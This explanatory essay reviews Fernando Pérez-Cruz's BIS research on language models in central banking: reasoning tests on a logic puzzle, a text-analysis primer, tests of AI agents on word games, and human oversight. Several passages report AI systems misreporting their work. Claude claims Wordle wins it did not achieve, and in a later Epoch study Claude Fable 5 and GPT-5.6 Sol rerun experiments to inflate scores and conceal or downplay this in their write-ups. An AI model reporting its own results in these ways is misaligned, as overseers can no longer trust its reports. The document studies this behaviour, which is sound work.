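# Fernando Pérez-Cruz on generative AI in central banks: uses, risks and oversight

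## Background and the logic-puzzle test of January 2024

Fernando Pérez-Cruz is a machine-learning researcher and a Senior Adviser in the Monetary and Economic Department of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). His BIS papers spell his name Perez-Cruz. According to the BIS's profile *Fernando Perez-Cruz*, he received a doctorate in electrical engineering from the Technical University of Madrid in 2000, has held posts at Bell Labs, Amazon, Princeton and the University Carlos III in Madrid, and is an adjunct professor of computer science at ETH Zurich. From 2018 to 2023 he was chief data scientist at the Swiss Data Science Center (SDSC). The SDSC's page *Fernando Perez-Cruz* lists his projects there, which involved avalanche forecasts, particle accelerators, bridge design and Swiss parliamentary records.

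The BIS, in Basel, serves central banks. In his speech *Artificial intelligence and central banks*, Tao Zhang (2025), then the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, described three ways it helps them: it provides a forum for discussion, hosts committees where central banks and regulators agree on common approaches, and experiments with new technology through its Innovation Hub. The BIS also publishes research, with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' and not necessarily its own. Pérez-Cruz's BIS papers carry this disclaimer and nearly all have co-authors, so the positions in them are his and his co-authors', not the BIS's.

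Most of these papers concern large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce text. *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), a chapter in the BIS's annual report for 2024, explains how they work. An LLM turns words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the words have similar meanings. The embedding of an ambiguous word depends on its context, so "bond" is close to "treasury" in one sentence and to "spy" in another. LLMs also hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent, confident statements that are false, because training rewards a plausible next word whether or not it is true.

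Central banks were using machine learning in statistics, macroeconomic analysis, and bank regulation and supervision well before generative AI became famous. Zhang's examples include the Bank of Canada's monitoring of economic activity and banknote demand, the detection of suspicious payment networks, and nowcasting, which means estimating the current state of the economy before official figures appear. These tasks involve finding patterns in data, and the results can usually be checked later, as when the official GDP figure is published. Pérez-Cruz's paper of January 2024 examined a different use, asking a language model to reason through an economic argument, which has no such check built in.

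### Cheryl's birthday

In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (BIS Bulletin no. 83, 2024), Perez-Cruz and Shin gave a logic puzzle to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Hyun Song Shin, an economist who edited the series, had published on the logic of common knowledge in 1993, which may explain the choice of puzzle.

The puzzle went viral in 2015. According to *Cheryl's Birthday* (2017), Joseph Yeo set it for that year's Singapore and Asian Schools Math Olympiad, adapting a version that he later traced to a 2006 entry on a mathematics help site. Cheryl gives her friends Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day, and each knows which of the two the other was told. Albert says that he doesn't know the birthday, but knows that Bernard doesn't know it either. Bernard replies that he now knows it, and Albert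 says that now he does too.

The table gives the ten dates, along with the months that Perez-Cruz and Shin substituted in the second half of their test.

| Month in the original | Month in the altered version | Days |
|---|---|---|
| May | October | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | January | 17, 18 |
| July | April | 14, 16 |
| August | December | 14, 15, 17 |

Albert's first remark eliminates half the dates. The days 18 and 19 each occur only once in the list, so if Cheryl had told Bernard either number, he would have known the answer at once (18 June or 19 May). Albert is certain that this did not happen, which is possible only if his month contains neither date. This rules out all five dates in May and June.

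That leaves 14 and 16 July and 14, 15 and 17 August. Bernard now knows the answer, so his number cannot be 14, which fits both months. The remaining dates are 16 July and 15 and 17 August. Albert is now sure of the answer too, so his month cannot be August, which still has two possible dates. The birthday is 16 July.

A footnote in the Bulletin restates this in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. Albert can tell the rows of the table apart, and Bernard can tell the days apart. A person knows something when it holds at every date he still considers possible. "Bernard knows the birthday" is therefore the set {19 May, 18 June}, and "Albert knows that Bernard does not know" is the set of dates whose row contains neither. Each public statement shrinks the list, and the same definition then applies to the remaining dates.

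Perez-Cruz and Shin picked the puzzle because it requires both reasoning about what people know about each other's knowledge and counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would follow if something false were true. The solver has to see that if Cheryl had told Albert "May", he could not have said what he said.

### Six runs of GPT-4

Pérez-Cruz and Shin put the puzzle to GPT-4 six times and cleared its memory between runs. Three runs used the original wording, copied from Wikipedia. GPT-4 solved the puzzle in all three and explained its answer in a different style each time. Pérez-Cruz and Shin concede that this variety made GPT-4 look as if it really understood the puzzle.

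For the other three runs, Perez-Cruz and Shin kept the days and the logic but changed the months as in the table. They also changed the names. Cheryl became Jonnie, Albert became John and Bernard became Jon, according to their *Online annex for "Testing the cognitive limits of large language models"*. The answer to the altered puzzle is 16 April.

In the first altered run, GPT-4 wrote that the birthday could not be in "May or June", months that appear only in the original puzzle, where ruling them out is the correct first step. GPT-4 then misapplied this step to the altered puzzle. It eliminated both January dates but only 19 October, leaving 15 and 16 October on the list. This made it impossible to deduce the right answer, and GPT-4 gave 17 December as the definite one. Perez-Cruz and Shin write that no further progress was possible after the misstep and that GPT-4 carried on regardless.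 But 17 December does follow from the faulty list, because 17 is the only day that appears just once among the seven remaining dates, so GPT-4 may simply have continued reasoning from its mistake.

In the second run, GPT-4 also brought up May and June, made several logical errors and gave another confident wrong answer. In the third, its reasoning was again flawed and did not lead to 16 April, but it gave that answer anyway. Perez-Cruz and Shin call the stray months "muscle memory". They identify two key weaknesses in the first run: GPT-4 failed to reason properly with counterfactuals, and it was unaware of its own ignorance. They add that earlier GPT versions and other models did worse, but do not report the output.

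They advised central banks to be cautious wherever a task needs careful and rigorous economic reasoning, because the models of the day fell short of what high-stakes analysis requires. Their caution did not extend to machine learning in data management, macroeconomic analysis or supervision, where they saw quick and tangible progress. They also acknowledged that AI could greatly change the economy even if language models never reasoned well.

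### Whether language is enough

Perez-Cruz and Shin then connect the result to an older dispute over whether more text and larger networks will fix the failures of language models, or whether there is a limit to the knowledge that can be drawn from language alone.

Perez-Cruz and Shin cite two studies for the first view. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that abilities such as three-digit addition appear only once a network passes a certain size. Bubeck and colleagues studied GPT-4 in 2023 and argued that words like "reason" and "knowledge" properly apply to it. For the sceptical view, Perez-Cruz and Shin cite Bender and Koller's 2020 paper, for the claim that such models parrot text, and Browning and LeCun, who argued in 2022 that language leaves out the tacit knowledge people gain by dealing with the physical world. Perez-Cruz and Shin lean towards the sceptics. They write that counterfactual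 statements rest on a web of beliefs that includes this tacit knowledge, so a system made only of language should break down on them.

A lack of acquaintance with the physical world is unlikely to explain GPT-4's errors in the altered runs of the Cheryl's birthday puzzle, though it may matter for counterfactuals in general ("if the central bank had raised rates a year earlier…"). The puzzle supplies everything needed to solve it, namely ten dates, three statements and one rule for crossing dates out. A short program with no experience of anything can solve problems of this kind, and researchers who build such puzzles use one to produce the answer key.

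### How much six runs can carry

Six runs of one model on one puzzle is very little data. If the wording made no difference and three of the six runs were going to contain sound reasoning anyway, there would be a one in twenty chance that all three used the original wording, which is only suggestive. The final answers are weaker evidence still, with three out of three correct on the original wording and one out of three on the altered wording. The stray "May" and "June" are better evidence than either count, because they are difficult to explain except by recall.

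The changes were also less incidental than the paper suggests. The authors altered names and months together, and Jonnie, John and Jon are easy to confuse in a puzzle that is entirely about who knows what. A human solver might well mix them up.

Perez-Cruz and Shin did not try step-by-step instructions or other known ways of getting better answers. In the annex, they explain that they wanted to know whether a model gives a reliable argument when someone simply asks for one. They compare a user who keeps adjusting the prompt until the answer comes out right to a teacher learning how to draw the answer from a pupil. They also argue that real questions are open-ended and that no prompt can contain everything that matters. This is a fair defence of their claim about reliability, but a weaker one of their claim about understanding. An instruction to work step by step reveals nothing about the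 solution, so a model that succeeds with it had the ability all along.

Chan (2024), in *Understanding Logical Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, made much the same objection, that the Bulletin's test cannot distinguish a model that is unable to reason from one that can but doesn't. Chan reran the test in August 2024 on a larger scale, with ten variants for each kind of change and three trials of each variant. GPT-4 again solved the original every time. Contrary to the Bulletin's findings, it now also did well with new names, months or days. It scored zero only when Chan rearranged the pattern of dates so that the puzzle needed a new solution. On a less famous version of the puzzle, with a different dialogue, it scored 33% when the dates were rearranged. Chan guesses that the original puzzle's fame lowers the score by making a memorised answer hard to avoid.

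Perez-Cruz and Shin predicted that the error would soon disappear, because the Bulletin's correct analysis would enter the training text once it was online. The error on changed names and months did disappear within eight months, but probably not for that reason. Chan used randomly chosen names and dates that differed from the Bulletin's, so memorising the Bulletin would not have been enough. The GPT-4 in use in August 2024 may also have differed from the late 2023 model.

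Other work from the GPT-4 period supports the general pattern more strongly than the Bulletin does alone. Researchers at MIT and Boston University changed the rules of eleven familiar tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The Decoder reported in *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds* that all four did much worse on the altered tasks. When the researchers moved a few chess pieces from their starting squares, the models did no better than chance at judging whether moves were legal, according to MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated*.

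### Altered puzzles in 2025 and 2026

The GPT-4 result is now out of date. The main change since then is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Pérez-Cruz and Shin left step-by-step work out of their test, but it is now the normal way to run a strong model.

The closest successor to their experiment comes from Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, published in March 2026. They used puzzles from the same family, such as the one about muddy children: a father announces that at least one child has a muddy forehead, each child sees every forehead but their own, and the children work out their own state from the others' answers over several rounds. The authors retold the classic puzzles as new stories about gymnasts or patients at a clinic and left the logic alone. That is the Bulletin's manipulation, done over hundreds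 of puzzles. GPT-5 scored a perfect 1.00 on the old stories and on the new ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and a reasoning version of Qwen 3 came within half a percentage point of that. GPT-4, on the muddy children, got 52%, about what a coin would get. (So, roughly, did the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, with 46%. The prompt demanded the verdict first and the explanation after it, which probably hurts any model that does no thinking beforehand.)

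Gabay and colleagues then changed the puzzles' structure as well, so that each participant saw only a random selection of the others and no familiar shortcut worked. GPT-5's score fell to 0.34 on the classic stories and 0.56 on the new ones, and the other models' scores also fell sharply. These puzzles are inherently harder, so unfamiliarity does not explain the whole drop. But GPT-5 did worse when the story was famous, which looks like Chan's effect again.

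Several groups have isolated that effect by making famous puzzles easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles slightly to make their answers obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the puzzle is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some work. With 15 purple and 15 yellow they obviously can, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% on the originals to 74.2% on the easy versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and the older GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%.

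When the same team moved the easy puzzles into new settings, with football fans in place of chameleons, every model improved. In the Bulletin, new names had made performance worse. Both results make sense if the models were relying on remembered solutions. The familiar wording would have prompted the right answer to Cheryl's birthday but the wrong one to the edited chameleon puzzle, so removing it would hurt in the first case and help in the second.

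Reasoning at length narrows the gap but does not close it. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. o3 solved 59.7% of the altered versions and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed.

In June 2026, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues published the same sort of comparison for riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*, and tested people as well as models. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is no trick. Nine models averaged 84.9% on real riddles and 50.7% on altered ones, while 100 human volunteers scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The more reliably models could recite a riddle from its opening words, the worse they did on its altered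 version. The researchers ran every model with its thinking mode off, so these figures don't show the models at full strength. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% across the two kinds of riddle.

Changing the names in a familiar problem no longer makes a strong model fail, but changing the problem while keeping the familiar wording sometimes still does. For a central bank, the most likely danger is probably a textbook case with one condition altered, for example applying the standard account of a rate rise to a country that pegs its currency. None of these studies tested this kind of case.

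Later BIS texts repeated the 2024 finding without updating it, and stated it more broadly. The Bulletin had reported six runs of GPT-4, but by June of that year the annual report cited the finding as a fact about current LLMs in general and added that AI could not yet do tasks requiring "logical reasoning and judgment". In October 2025 Zhang told a conference in Mumbai, without giving a source, that AI models struggle when someone rephrases a familiar problem and that this shows a lack of true understanding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solves retold puzzles almost without error, was already available by then.

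## A guide to analysing text and a test of AI agents, December 2024 to February 2025

Pérez-Cruz doubted GPT-4's reasoning but recommended language models for other work. *Large language models* (Kwon, Park, Perez-Cruz and Rungcharoenkitkul, 2024), a primer in the BIS's December *Quarterly Review*, shows economists how to turn large archives of text into data. Two months later, Pérez-Cruz and Shin published a test of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps by themselves, for example by operating a computer. In the primer, an economist gives a model one small job at a time and checks the results after each one. The agents had to do everything themselves, including judging whether they had succeeded, and they judged this badly.

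### How a model turns text into numbers

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, allow a kind of arithmetic with meanings. In the primer's example, the embedding for Madrid, minus Spain, plus Korea, gives Seoul. Economists had used embeddings for years before ChatGPT, but older programs such as Word2vec gave each word one fixed list, so "bank" had the same embedding in "river bank" and "central bank".

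The transformer, the type of neural network behind current LLMs, solves this with a calculation known as attention. For each pair of words, it computes how much one should influence the reading of the other. BIS's *Online glossary* (2024), published with the primer, gives the formula:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW^Q)(XW^K)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)XW^V$$

Here X has one row of numbers per word. Three matrices, learned in training, turn each row into a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key gives the score for that pair. Dividing by the square root of the key's length, d_k, keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function then turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1. The network averages the values using those weights and adds the result to the word's embedding. One of the primer's examples mentions both a river bank and the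 European Central Bank, and the first "bank" ends up close to "water" and the second close to "inflation". GPT-3 has 96 layers, each of which runs 96 of these calculations in parallel.

Attention alone does not account for word order, so the transformer also adds numbers that represent each word's position. These allow it to distinguish "The bank raises rates to lower inflation" from "The bank lowers rates to raise inflation".

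The first transformer was a translation system in which an encoder turned the source text into embeddings and a decoder turned those into the other language. Later models mostly keep only one of the two. BERT, an encoder, uses the words on both sides of each word, while GPT, a decoder, uses only the words before it, which is why it can generate text. Kwon and colleagues compare GPT to a forecast that uses its own earlier values, and BERT to an estimate that uses the full sample. They think encoders often suit economists better, because the text is already complete and the job is to classify it. Encoders are also smaller and faster, but they need fine-tuning on hand-labelled examples, whereas a chatbot can often manage with instructions and a few examples in the prompt.

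### What moved US share prices

The primer's method has four steps: organise the data, extract the main themes, analyse them quantitatively and evaluate the result. Kwon and colleagues demonstrate it by studying the reasons news reports gave for movements in US share prices from 2021 to 2023, when inflation surged and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply.

They collected 63,388 articles and split them into 349,896 chunks of 100 words, so that good and bad news in the same article could count separately. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, turned each word into a list of 4,096 numbers, and they averaged the lists in each chunk to represent it.

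In the primer's general advice on preparing text, Kwon and colleagues tell researchers to reduce words to their base forms, so that "lowered" becomes "lower". This helps programs that count words, but it seems unsuited to transformers, which learn from ordinary text. It also removes tense, which matters when researchers want to know whether a central bank has cut rates or might cut them.

For the second step, a clustering program called BERTopic grouped chunks with similar embeddings. More than half of the chunks, 190,477, belonged to no specific topic, so the team dropped them. It also removed clusters with too few articles and chunks that fitted their cluster only loosely. The team then used an older statistical method, which groups words by how often they occur together, to merge the nearly 2,000 remaining topics. It used Llama to draft a name for each group, and the economists corrected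 the names by hand. For example, Llama labelled a group with the keywords "profit", "forecast" and "quarter" as "Equities and corporate earnings", which the economists changed to "Fundamentals".

They ended up with 38,751 chunks, about 11% of the original number, in three categories: fundamentals (16,879), market sentiment (14,468) and monetary policy (7,404). The categories reflect economic theory as much as the articles, since they match the textbook account in which a share price depends on expected dividends, investors' appetite for risk and the risk-free interest rate.

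A larger Llama model then scored each chunk as negative, neutral or positive for share prices, and the team added up the scores by week. The market sentiment score had a correlation of 0.64 with weekly returns on the S&P 500, compared with 0.52 for fundamentals and 0.30 for monetary policy. The correlation for monetary policy rose above 0.6 in 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates fastest, and fell after the increases stopped. Kwon and colleagues suggest that strong fundamentals may have offset the effect of higher rates.

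These correlations do not show causation. Financial journalists write about the market after it moves, so an article about gloomy investors may be describing the previous day's fall. Kwon and colleagues mostly write of "perceived drivers", which is accurate, but they also claim in their summary that market sentiment "exerts substantial influence", which the exercise can't establish.

The economists warn of three pitfalls: expecting too much of the models, managing computing power badly and using too little human judgement when evaluating the output. Their own example handles the first two well by giving the models narrow jobs and running the largest one only on the 11% of chunks that survived the filtering. On the third, they checked the topics by hand but report no such check of the sentiment scores. As evidence that the scores are sound, they show that the scores track the market.

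### A model that may already know the outcome

Kwon and colleagues recommend judging a model by its predictions on data excluded from its training. This is difficult with an LLM, because its training text may include the test documents or later accounts of the events being predicted. The primer does not discuss this problem, which Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan call training leakage in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2024).

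They gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and it completed 344 of them word for word. Telling it to ignore anything after the bill's date only reduced that to 330. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the same kind of instruction raised exact completions from 60 to 73. They also cite a study by Sarkar and Vafa in which Llama 2 was given company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked to name the risks ahead. It mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

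Ludwig and colleagues also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate, which they attribute to leakage. This is much weaker evidence of leakage than the exact completions. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so predicting failure every time would have been slightly more accurate.

The safest remedy is to use a model with published, fixed weights and test it only on documents written after its release. Confidential documents that have never been public also work, and central banks have plenty of them. The first remedy leaves little to test on in macroeconomics, where data arrive slowly. A model released in mid-2024 can be tested on fewer than thirty monthly inflation figures and perhaps no recession.

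Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, after the period covered by the primer's articles. Ludwig and colleagues allow the use of such a model when a researcher is only describing a complete collection of texts, as Kwon and colleagues do. But leakage could still distort the sentiment scores. If Llama's training data showed that shares fell in 2022, and this led it to score ambiguous passages from that year as negative, the correlation with returns would be too high.

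Even without leakage, the scores depend on choices that seem minor. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label headlines from 2019 as good or bad news, using nine prompts with each model, and compared the labels with share returns. The estimated relationship changed in size and sometimes in direction with the model and the prompt. They propose having people label a small random sample, measuring how the model's errors vary with the quantity of interest, and subtracting that bias from the estimate. The primer also advises testing several prompts against validation data "wherever possible", but its example includes no such test.

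### Why test whole tasks

In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) begin by criticising benchmarks, which set single, well-defined problems with a clear score. A person's exam result is informative because anyone who can do the mathematics can also find the right page, notice that a question allows several answers and type each answer in the right box. Nobody can assume the same of an AI system. Perez-Cruz and Shin expected models to beat even the hardest benchmarks sooner than most people thought, but argued that this would bring them no closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any human task.

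Perez-Cruz and Shin use interest rate decisions as their example from central banking. Running the usual forecasting models on the usual data is routine, but policymakers also have to notice what they don't know, look for other indicators and change course when the evidence warrants it. This matters most at turning points, such as 2021, when inflation rose rapidly after the Covid shock. Perez-Cruz and Shin therefore chose tasks in which an agent would have to notice its mistakes and recover from them.

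The tasks were three *New York Times* games, which are very different from monetary policy. A game has a right answer and gives immediate feedback, whereas a central bank may wait a year or more to learn whether it misjudged inflation. An agent that can't tell whether it has won a word game is unlikely to cope with such slow feedback, though an agent may fail at this even if it recognises when it has won.

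### Sixty-three days of Wordle

In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the correct place, yellow tiles mark letters that are in the word but in the wrong place, and grey tiles mark letters that are not in the word.

Perez-Cruz and Shin mainly tested Claude with Computer Use, a version of Anthropic's model that reads screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. It handled incidental steps well, such as accepting the privacy notice, closing the instructions and clicking again when a button didn't respond. But it misread tile colours, and when the game rejected a word, it typed the next one without deleting the first. On 29 December it entered WALK, which was one letter short, and then tried MASH, which left WALKM on the board. Its next three guesses had no effect because the row was full, but it reported that it had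 won with the last of them, HAPPY.

To find the source of the errors, Perez-Cruz and Shin gave the same 63 puzzles to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an ordinary chat window. They wrote a more detailed prompt and supplied a picture of the board after each guess. They then did the same with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

| Result over 63 games | Claude operating a computer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in chat | o1 in chat |
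|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 17 | 34 | 50 |
| Falsely declared victory | 42 | 16 | 5 |
| Ran out of guesses without claiming a win | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gave up, or complained that the feedback was wrong | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Claude falsely declared victory in exactly two-thirds of the games it played on the computer. Perez-Cruz and Shin regard this as the most worrying result, because nobody can leave an agent to work alone if it does not reliably report failure. They conclude that the agents lack the self-awareness to recognise their mistakes. Misreading the screen explains some of the false claims, since Claude would conclude that it had won if it misread five tiles as green. This does not explain the 16 games in which it got stuck on an invalid word and still declared victory. People who lose at Wordle generally know that they have lost, although Perez-Cruz and Shin did not test human players for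 comparison.

The results for o1 show how small errors add up. With accurate feedback, Perez-Cruz and Shin judged it about as good as a skilled human player. When it had to read the board from a picture, it misread the colour of fewer than 2% of letters but failed 13 of the 63 games, or about 20%. For example, if it misread 1.1% of letters, each game took four guesses (20 letters) and any misreading lost the game, the chance of an error-free game would be 0.989^20, or about 0.80, so it would fail one game in five. If o1 caught and corrected nine out of ten misreadings, the failure rate would fall to about 2%.

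In seven of its failures, o1 reported that the feedback was wrong but did not recheck the picture, even though the feedback was its own reading of that picture. It did recover from its occasional counting errors when choosing words, so it could correct itself, but only inconsistently.

The other tests were smaller. In Face Quiz, Claude identified 37 of 52 people in photographs and handled the game's controls well. In Flashback, a game of placing historical events on a timeline, it identified the right order but kept dropping events too low on the screen. After one of its two games, it reported a perfect 20 points when it had scored 16. OpenAI's agent, Operator, could not open the *New York Times* games because of a legal dispute between OpenAI and the newspaper, so it played a similar word game elsewhere. In its first attempt, it stopped after 17 minutes and four words and reported that it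 had finished.

### Two objections

Perez-Cruz and Shin consider two reasons why testing whole tasks might be unnecessary. One is that machine learning works best on narrow problems. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins but can't do anything else. A future system could combine such specialists with a gatekeeper model that chooses which one to use. They reply that the gatekeeper would still have to evaluate the specialists' answers and its own choice of specialist, so it would need the same capacity for self-criticism. This seems right, though it supports testing the gatekeeper more than testing every specialist on whole tasks.

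The other objection is that a truly general AI could, by definition, correct itself, so the problem will disappear when AGI arrives. Perez-Cruz and Shin call this circular. They add that the objection might be credible if models learned only by predicting raw data, but developers also train them on human feedback and worked examples, and some abilities will appear only if someone trains for them. This reply is weaker than the first. Training that rewards correct final answers also rewards a model for catching its own mistakes, even if nobody intends to teach that skill, and o1's recovery from counting errors may be an example.

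### Agents in 2026

Agents can now do far longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives METR's figures as about 40 minutes for o1, six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

Researchers have also tested AI on whole tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. When one Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

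AI agents still struggle to change course. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach. They responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found a similar gap in November 2026. Models kept improving quickly, but METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. This evidence supports Perez-Cruz and Shin's point about turning points better than Wordle does,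 although it concerns AI research and not economics.

Agents still misreport success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a study in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out.

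The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but its training data included the published method, so Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory. This is the same leakage problem that affects forecasts, here in a test of research ability.

The misreporting differs from what happened in Wordle, where Claude often seems not to have noticed that it had lost. In their recorded reasoning, both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, the ability to assess one's own work, which Perez-Cruz and Shin considered the most important thing missing, would not have been enough to prevent the misreporting. The researchers had to check every result themselves, and Owen and Bye note that this undercuts the value of using AI for such work.

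## Staff, in-house expertise and human oversight, 2025

Claude often reported a win at Wordle after losing. An agent that does this is safe to use only if somebody checks its work. In 2025 Pérez-Cruz co-wrote two papers that are relevant to who could do the checking. One is about central banks' own staff, and the other is about commercial banks and insurers, whose regulators expect them to understand the models they use.

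### Copilots and agents

*Artificial intelligence and human capital* (BIS Bulletin no. 100, 2025), which Pérez-Cruz wrote with Bell, Gadanecz and two others, describes two ways central banks might use language models. A copilot helps a person who prompts it and checks its output, while an agent does a defined task by itself. Pérez-Cruz and Shin had already sketched both scenarios at the end of their Wordle paper, with help from three of the Bulletin's other authors.

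| | Copilots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Internal chatbots that know the bank's documents and policies, data analysis, checking transactions, writing reports, coding | Gathering data and updating economic forecasts in real time, checking transactions automatically |
| Jobs | Staff keep their roles and have more time for complex work | The bank may need fewer people in some roles, but new tasks appear |
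| What people still do | Write the prompts, interpret the output, make the decisions | Supervise the agents, interpret their findings, make the high-level decisions |
| Focus of training | Working with AI tools and with technical colleagues | Advanced technical skills, managing and supervising AI systems |

Bell and colleagues regard copilots and agents as ends of a continuum. When a transaction needs checking, a copilot helps a member of staff verify it, whereas an agent verifies it alone and the member of staff sees only the agent's report.

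They wrote that central banks were already using copilots, and that agents could transform the work within the next decade. Agents have improved faster than that timetable suggests, but METR's figures for them are based on a 50% success threshold, which no central bank would accept for its payments. Perez-Cruz and Shin compare agents to self-driving cars, which seemed almost ready a decade earlier but then took years to handle rare situations.

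### Skills, hiring and pay

Both scenarios require people who understand AI and central banking, and few do. With copilots, existing staff do most of the learning. Economists, lawyers and statisticians have to use the tools, interpret the results and tell technical colleagues what to change.

To use agents, central banks would also need more machine-learning researchers, engineers, data specialists, AI ethics officers and AI trainers. These specialists would have to understand a central bank's purpose and the rules that bind it, because their tools would act without a person approving each step. Central banks would also have to take more care with data, because an agent may carry on despite a broken link or a wrongly formatted number that someone using a copilot may notice.

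Bell and colleagues support their case with a May 2024 survey of 52 central banks. Almost 90% said recruitment had become harder over the previous five years, and 83% said workforce planning had become more complex. Cyber security, IT, fintech, data science and AI were among the hardest areas to recruit for. Legal restrictions on recruitment affected 58%. For example, 47% had rules on where they could find candidates, such as hiring only through civil service exams, and 43% had citizenship requirements.

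Central banks may be unable to match private salaries for the best AI specialists, and candidates may expect slow promotion. Bell and colleagues suggest competing instead on public mission, access to unusual data, interesting projects and training. They offer no evidence on how many specialists would accept lower pay for these benefits. The survey measures how hard recruitment is in general, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about AI specialists in particular.

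Retraining is the main alternative to hiring, but many central banks doubted that their experienced staff could learn new skills and ways of working. Contractors can fill short gaps, but using them does some harm to continuity, information security and the bank's internal culture. Bell and colleagues recommend a mixture, with permanent staff providing stability and institutional knowledge, but they do not compare the costs of hiring, retraining and contracting. A stronger argument for in-house expertise may be that a central bank with no specialists of its own can't judge what its contractors deliver.

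The Bulletin also calls for clear rules on ethics, data privacy, accountability and compliance. A central bank could write some of the rules for copilots as it learns how staff use the tools, but the Bulletin recommends building the rules for agents into their design from the start.

### Outside or internal models

A central bank also has to decide whose model to use. According to the BIS's annual report for 2024, which is not Pérez-Cruz's work, outside models are cheaper, at least at first, but make a central bank dependent on a few suppliers. That concern has grown, and a survey from late 2025 and early 2026, covered in Devdiscourse's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, found that 69% of respondents from the financial industry and its regulators relied on OpenAI.

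In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out that AI suppliers may refuse to explain how a model works or what data it was trained on. Yet most financial firms lack the money and computing power to train a large language model themselves. The paper, from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, is about commercial banks and insurers, but a small central bank is in much the same position.

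They also explain why results can be hard to reproduce. A language model picks each word partly at random from the most likely options, so the same question can produce different answers. Users can often reduce this randomness, but a supplier can still change or withdraw the model.

As a middle course, a central bank can download a model such as Llama and run it on its own computers. Confidential documents then stay within the bank, and the model changes only when the bank changes it. The bank still does not know how the model was trained, however, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that even with published weights it is hard to predict what a model will do. The bank also has to pay for the hardware. *Artificial intelligence in central banks*, a journal article based on a BIS survey, describes the need for more computing power as pressing and costly.

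Developing a tool in-house, as BIS staff did with BISTRO and MaRCo@BIS, gives a central bank the most control and needs the most expertise.

### Who checks what

Bell and colleagues want a "human in the loop" whether the AI is a copilot or an agent. With a copilot, a person sees each piece of output before using it. Staff test an agent thoroughly and restrict it through prompts or fine-tuning before it works with "minimal human oversight". Afterwards, a person interprets the findings and makes the important decisions.

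The Wordle tests give reason to doubt both sets of checks. Pérez-Cruz and Shin instructed Claude to delete rejected words, but it didn't. They add that nobody could list every possible problem in a prompt. Once the work is done, a person who sees only an agent's report depends on the agent to disclose its failures.

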